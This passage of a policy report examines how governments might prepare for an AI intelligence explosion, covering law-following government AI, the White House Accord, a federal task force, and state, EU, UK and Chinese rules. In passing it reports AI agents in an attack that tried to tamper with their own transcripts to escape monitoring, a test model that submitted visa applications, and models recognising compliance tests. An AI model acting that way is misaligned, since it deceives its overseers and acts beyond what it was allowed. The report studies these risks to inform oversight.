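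If an official ordered such a system to stop paying benefits to people who had attended a protest, it would refuse and keep paying them. Other orders are less clear, and MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how confident an AI should be that a president's order conflicts with the constitution before it refuses. One answer is to require less confidence when the order could do more harm. The system could carry out a doubtful order to change a form, but stop and ask a court about a doubtful order to detain a thousand people, because a day's delay would do less damage than an unlawful mass arrest. When it objects to an order, it should do no more than refuse and report it. It should not lock the official out of the building, for example, because it would then be deciding for itself who governs.

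Requiring AI to obey the law would not stop a leader who changed the law first. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want AI to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power, even legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues are wary of adding values chosen by developers, and point to the anger in 2024 when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. An advantage of relying on law is that citizens can vote to change it. Both sides might accept a narrow ban on AI helping anyone cancel elections or ignore the courts, since it would protect the process by which people make laws.

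Some existing laws also don't work well for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that some actions that are harmless when one person takes them become harmful when vast numbers of fast AI agents do, and that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. Legislatures would have to amend those laws.

The largest obstacle is that no training method can yet guarantee that an advanced AI agent will obey the law, or any other set of rules. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that before giving agents government power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. Officials could test this by sending unlawful orders to a copy of the system, although the model might recognise the test.

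### Could the cure be dangerous?

Emergency powers often outlast emergencies. For more than four decades, US presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The plan above would make that harder, because the powers would end unless a court and then the legislature extended them. But it would offer little protection against a leader who controlled both. Narrow powers are therefore safer, because an order to isolate particular machines is much less useful to a would-be dictator than an order to shut down the internet.

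Wider use of AI in government could also make agencies dependent on it. After a few years, a benefits agency might have nobody left who could process a claim by hand, and would have to keep using a system it no longer trusted. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a ban on government AI but are sceptical of it, because citizens would miss out on better services, foreign governments might keep using AI, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise AI that they don't trust. These are good reasons to use AI, but the risk of dependence remains. Agencies could reduce it by keeping enough trained staff to run essential services, practising without AI every year, and using different suppliers for the executive and for the bodies that check it.

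### If no explosion comes

Money spent on preparation might also be wasted, since nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation is cheap, and that waiting for certainty would be like buying home insurance after seeing smoke. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing.

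The cheapest measures are the easiest to justify when the risk is uncertain. A plan that costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage is worth having if the chance of needing it is above one in a thousand. A $10 billion factory programme that would prevent the same damage would not be worth it on those grounds unless the need were certain. Governments can postpone some spending by agreeing now on what they will do if a warning sign appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a sign such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Postponing works only for things that a country can buy or build quickly after the warning, which excludes most factories.

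Expensive measures are easier to justify when they would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. Standby vaccine factories, protective equipment and disease monitoring would help in a natural pandemic. Tested backups would help a hospital recover from an attack by ordinary criminals, and a benefit system that can pay millions of people within days would help in any recession. Legislatures and courts already have to deal with governments that use AI, so they need good tools and staff who understand them even if progress doesn't speed up. Rules against unlawful conduct by government AI would protect prisoners and benefit claimants even if AI stopped improving.

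## What have governments done so far?

By early December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China had a law written for an intelligence explosion. The US federal government had voluntary promises from a few companies and a task force that had not yet reported. California and the EU had binding rules for the most capable models, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

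Chan and colleagues asked for visibility into companies' automated research, ways to steer or slow it, and preparation for its effects. Governments have done the most about visibility, but few of their rules require companies to report how much of their research AI now does.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company will:

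- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber security and biological and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
- have an independent auditor or evaluator check them too
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

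*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". The first commitment covers training, so it applies to models the public has never used. An auditor who checked those controls might learn a lot about how a company uses one model to build the next. But under the Accord, companies don't commit to measuring how fast their research is going or how much of it AI does. The reports also go to the company's own board, not to the government.

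RedState, a conservative site that otherwise welcomed the Accord, objected that it contains no standards. The companies have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports what they settled with the White House on 3 December:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
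| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to audit against. TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that the companies stressed the need for auditing standards and will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That leaves the industry to write many of its own auditing standards, the arrangement Karpf warned about.

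The companies at the meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. RedState also listed the heads of Amazon and Microsoft as signatories, but the White House did not name either company among those it met.

### A task force with 120 days

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). For now the term covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, including systems far less capable than people, so a federal body with "super intelligence" in its name is a body for AI in general.

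The main government action so far is the Super Intelligence Force. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it on 4 October. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027.

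The force has asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to what people warning of an intelligence explosion fear. The force is also building a system for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

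The force did not discuss any new laws at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It may do so later, because its charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force's report will also cover the consequences of excessive regulation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, objected that the force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. A later president could easily abolish it.

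Incident reports would help a government respond to something like the Hugging Face attack, but they would be a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion, which could begin without any breach. A company whose software improved faster every quarter would have no incident to report if its models behaved perfectly.

Two other federal bodies are involved:

- **The Justice Department** announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other crimes. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".
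- **The Federal Trade Commission** is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can demand internal documents, which no invited evaluator can do. But it enforces laws on consumer protection and competition, and rapid research breaks neither. It might have a case if a company publicly promised safety controls under the Accord and then misled people about them.

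### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, though several bills would go further than the Accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block models would be the first federal means of restraint. But if it covered only public release, a company could keep using a blocked model to build its successor.

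The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force, but she had not yet released the full text.

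The midterm elections changed the bill's chances. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

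Some Republicans might join them. Both parties have members who support compulsory risk frameworks for frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Voters were not necessarily asking for rules on automated research. Many were worried about electricity prices, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The bill that the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on 9 November deals with federal permits and would protect customers from the costs that data centres add to their electricity bills. Congress could therefore pass a lot of AI legislation in 2027 without learning anything about an intelligence explosion. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats had not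 decided whether to create a special committee on AI, because some incoming committee leaders feared losing their powers.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals directly with models used only inside a company. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Three of the law's provisions concern internal use:

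- The framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.
- It has to explain how the company reviews the risks before it decides to use a model extensively inside the company.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of these risks.

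This gives California a regular channel for information about unreleased models. The information it receives depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of the dangers listed in the law, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Faster research is not listed, so if a company's rate of progress tripled but its models showed no sign of these dangers, it could truthfully report that the risk was low and leave out the tripling.

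The law's requirement to report critical incidents is narrow too. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and the damage was small, so most of the law's categories would not apply. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack might qualify because Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, but a company's lawyers could dispute this at length. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, which is little to a leading developer.

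Since amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act has closely resembled California's SB 53, so the frameworks that companies publish under it will also have to cover internal use. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies.

Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, so a company could leave out a model it used only internally. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would help a regulator find a reliable auditor, but would not give that auditor the right to enter any company.

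The federal government has meanwhile tried to weaken state laws. A budget bill would have banned state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that a single national rulebook would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

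### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers of any of these laws. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this category.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from these providers, evaluate their models, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

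Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not stop an American company from using it for research in California, and could free some of the chips that had been serving European customers. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. That power might cover how the company uses the model internally, but it is new.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for companies to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. The code addresses the risk of an intelligence explosion more directly than the American laws do. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. A signatory's report on a model should also describe how the company has used it to develop other models, but the report isn't due until around the time the model goes on the market.

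### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests some of them before release, by agreement with the companies. A September government update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one, along with a single AI regulator.

China has binding rules for AI services offered to the public. Some services must undergo security assessments, and regulators can suspend those that break the rules. In July 2026 China added rules for AI that imitates human companions. But its main generative AI rules, issued in 2023, expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. An automated research laboratory in Beijing could therefore fall outside them. In 2025 China added AI security incidents to its national emergency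 plan, which the US federal government has not done.

### Why internal research escapes most rules

Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI as they regulate other products, by checking it when it reaches customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examine the American and European rules of 2025 and find three ways models used inside a company can escape oversight. A rule's wording may leave it unclear whether the rule covers them. Companies assess a model at one moment, but the internal version keeps changing. And regulators often don't know a model exists, so they can't ask about it.

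The European law, for example, is unclear about when it covers a company's own use of a model. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the market. The Act's preamble suggests that this can include a company's own use, but not when the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and models built solely for scientific research.

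Pistillo (2026), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out several readings under which the Act would cover internal deployment, then tests them against the Act's research exemptions. A company might argue that a model that only writes code for its successor is doing research. The Commission could reply that the model's work is essential to a product for customers, and that a general-purpose model the company also plans to sell was not built solely for science. Until the Commission or a court decides, a company can choose the reading that suits it.

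The other two gaps are easiest to see over time. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for research in February, and releases it in July. The company improves the model every few weeks, and by July the model has helped to train a stronger one that nobody outside the company knows about. California might receive two risk summaries in those months, and the EU might receive its first full report on the model in July. All three documents could be accurate about the model they described, but a regulator reading them would not learn that research had sped up or that a stronger model existed.

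California could narrow this gap without creating a new agency. The quarterly summaries already go to a state office, so legislators could require them to include a few figures, such as the growth in software efficiency and the share of chips that run AI researchers. The table compares each government's current measures with the three aims.

| Jurisdiction | Seeing automated research | Slowing it | Preparing for the effects |
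|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary: audits under the Accord, reported to company boards | Absent: bills pending | Absent: risk study under way |
| California | Binding: summaries of risk from internal use, with no measure of automation | Absent: fines only | Incident reports binding, no plan for an explosion |
| New York | Binding from January 2027, similar to California | Absent: fines only | Incident reports binding from January 2027, no plan for an explosion |
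| European Union | Binding for models on the market, unclear for internal ones. Details on AI research voluntary, under the code | Binding power over sales in Europe, untested over research | Incident reports binding, no plan for an explosion |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary: testing by agreement | Absent | No plan for an explosion |
| China | Binding for public services, absent for internal research | Binding for public services, absent for internal research | AI incidents in the national emergency plan |

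### Why governments have held back

The Trump administration's main reason for opposing a slowdown in AI development is competition with China. Trump has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies the advantage, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", AFP reports. Clayton also thinks being first would put the United States in a better position to deal with AI's dangers. Vice President Vance has said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

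The argument about China is a reason not to slow down only American companies. It is a much weaker reason not to ask them for information, since a confidential quarterly report would take little of a developer's time. The risk of spying is a reason to protect the office that receives the reports well, rather than to forgo reports. Clayton's second point also assumes that the leading country would still control its AI.

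Trump has also said that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. That may be true of fraudsters and hackers, but there might be no one to prosecute for an intelligence explosion, because a company could let AI take over its research without breaking any federal law.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would help European business. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. British ministers have long said that existing regulators should oversee most AI where it is used, so that the medical regulator, for example, deals with medical AI. But no existing British regulator is responsible for an AI system used only to build a better one.
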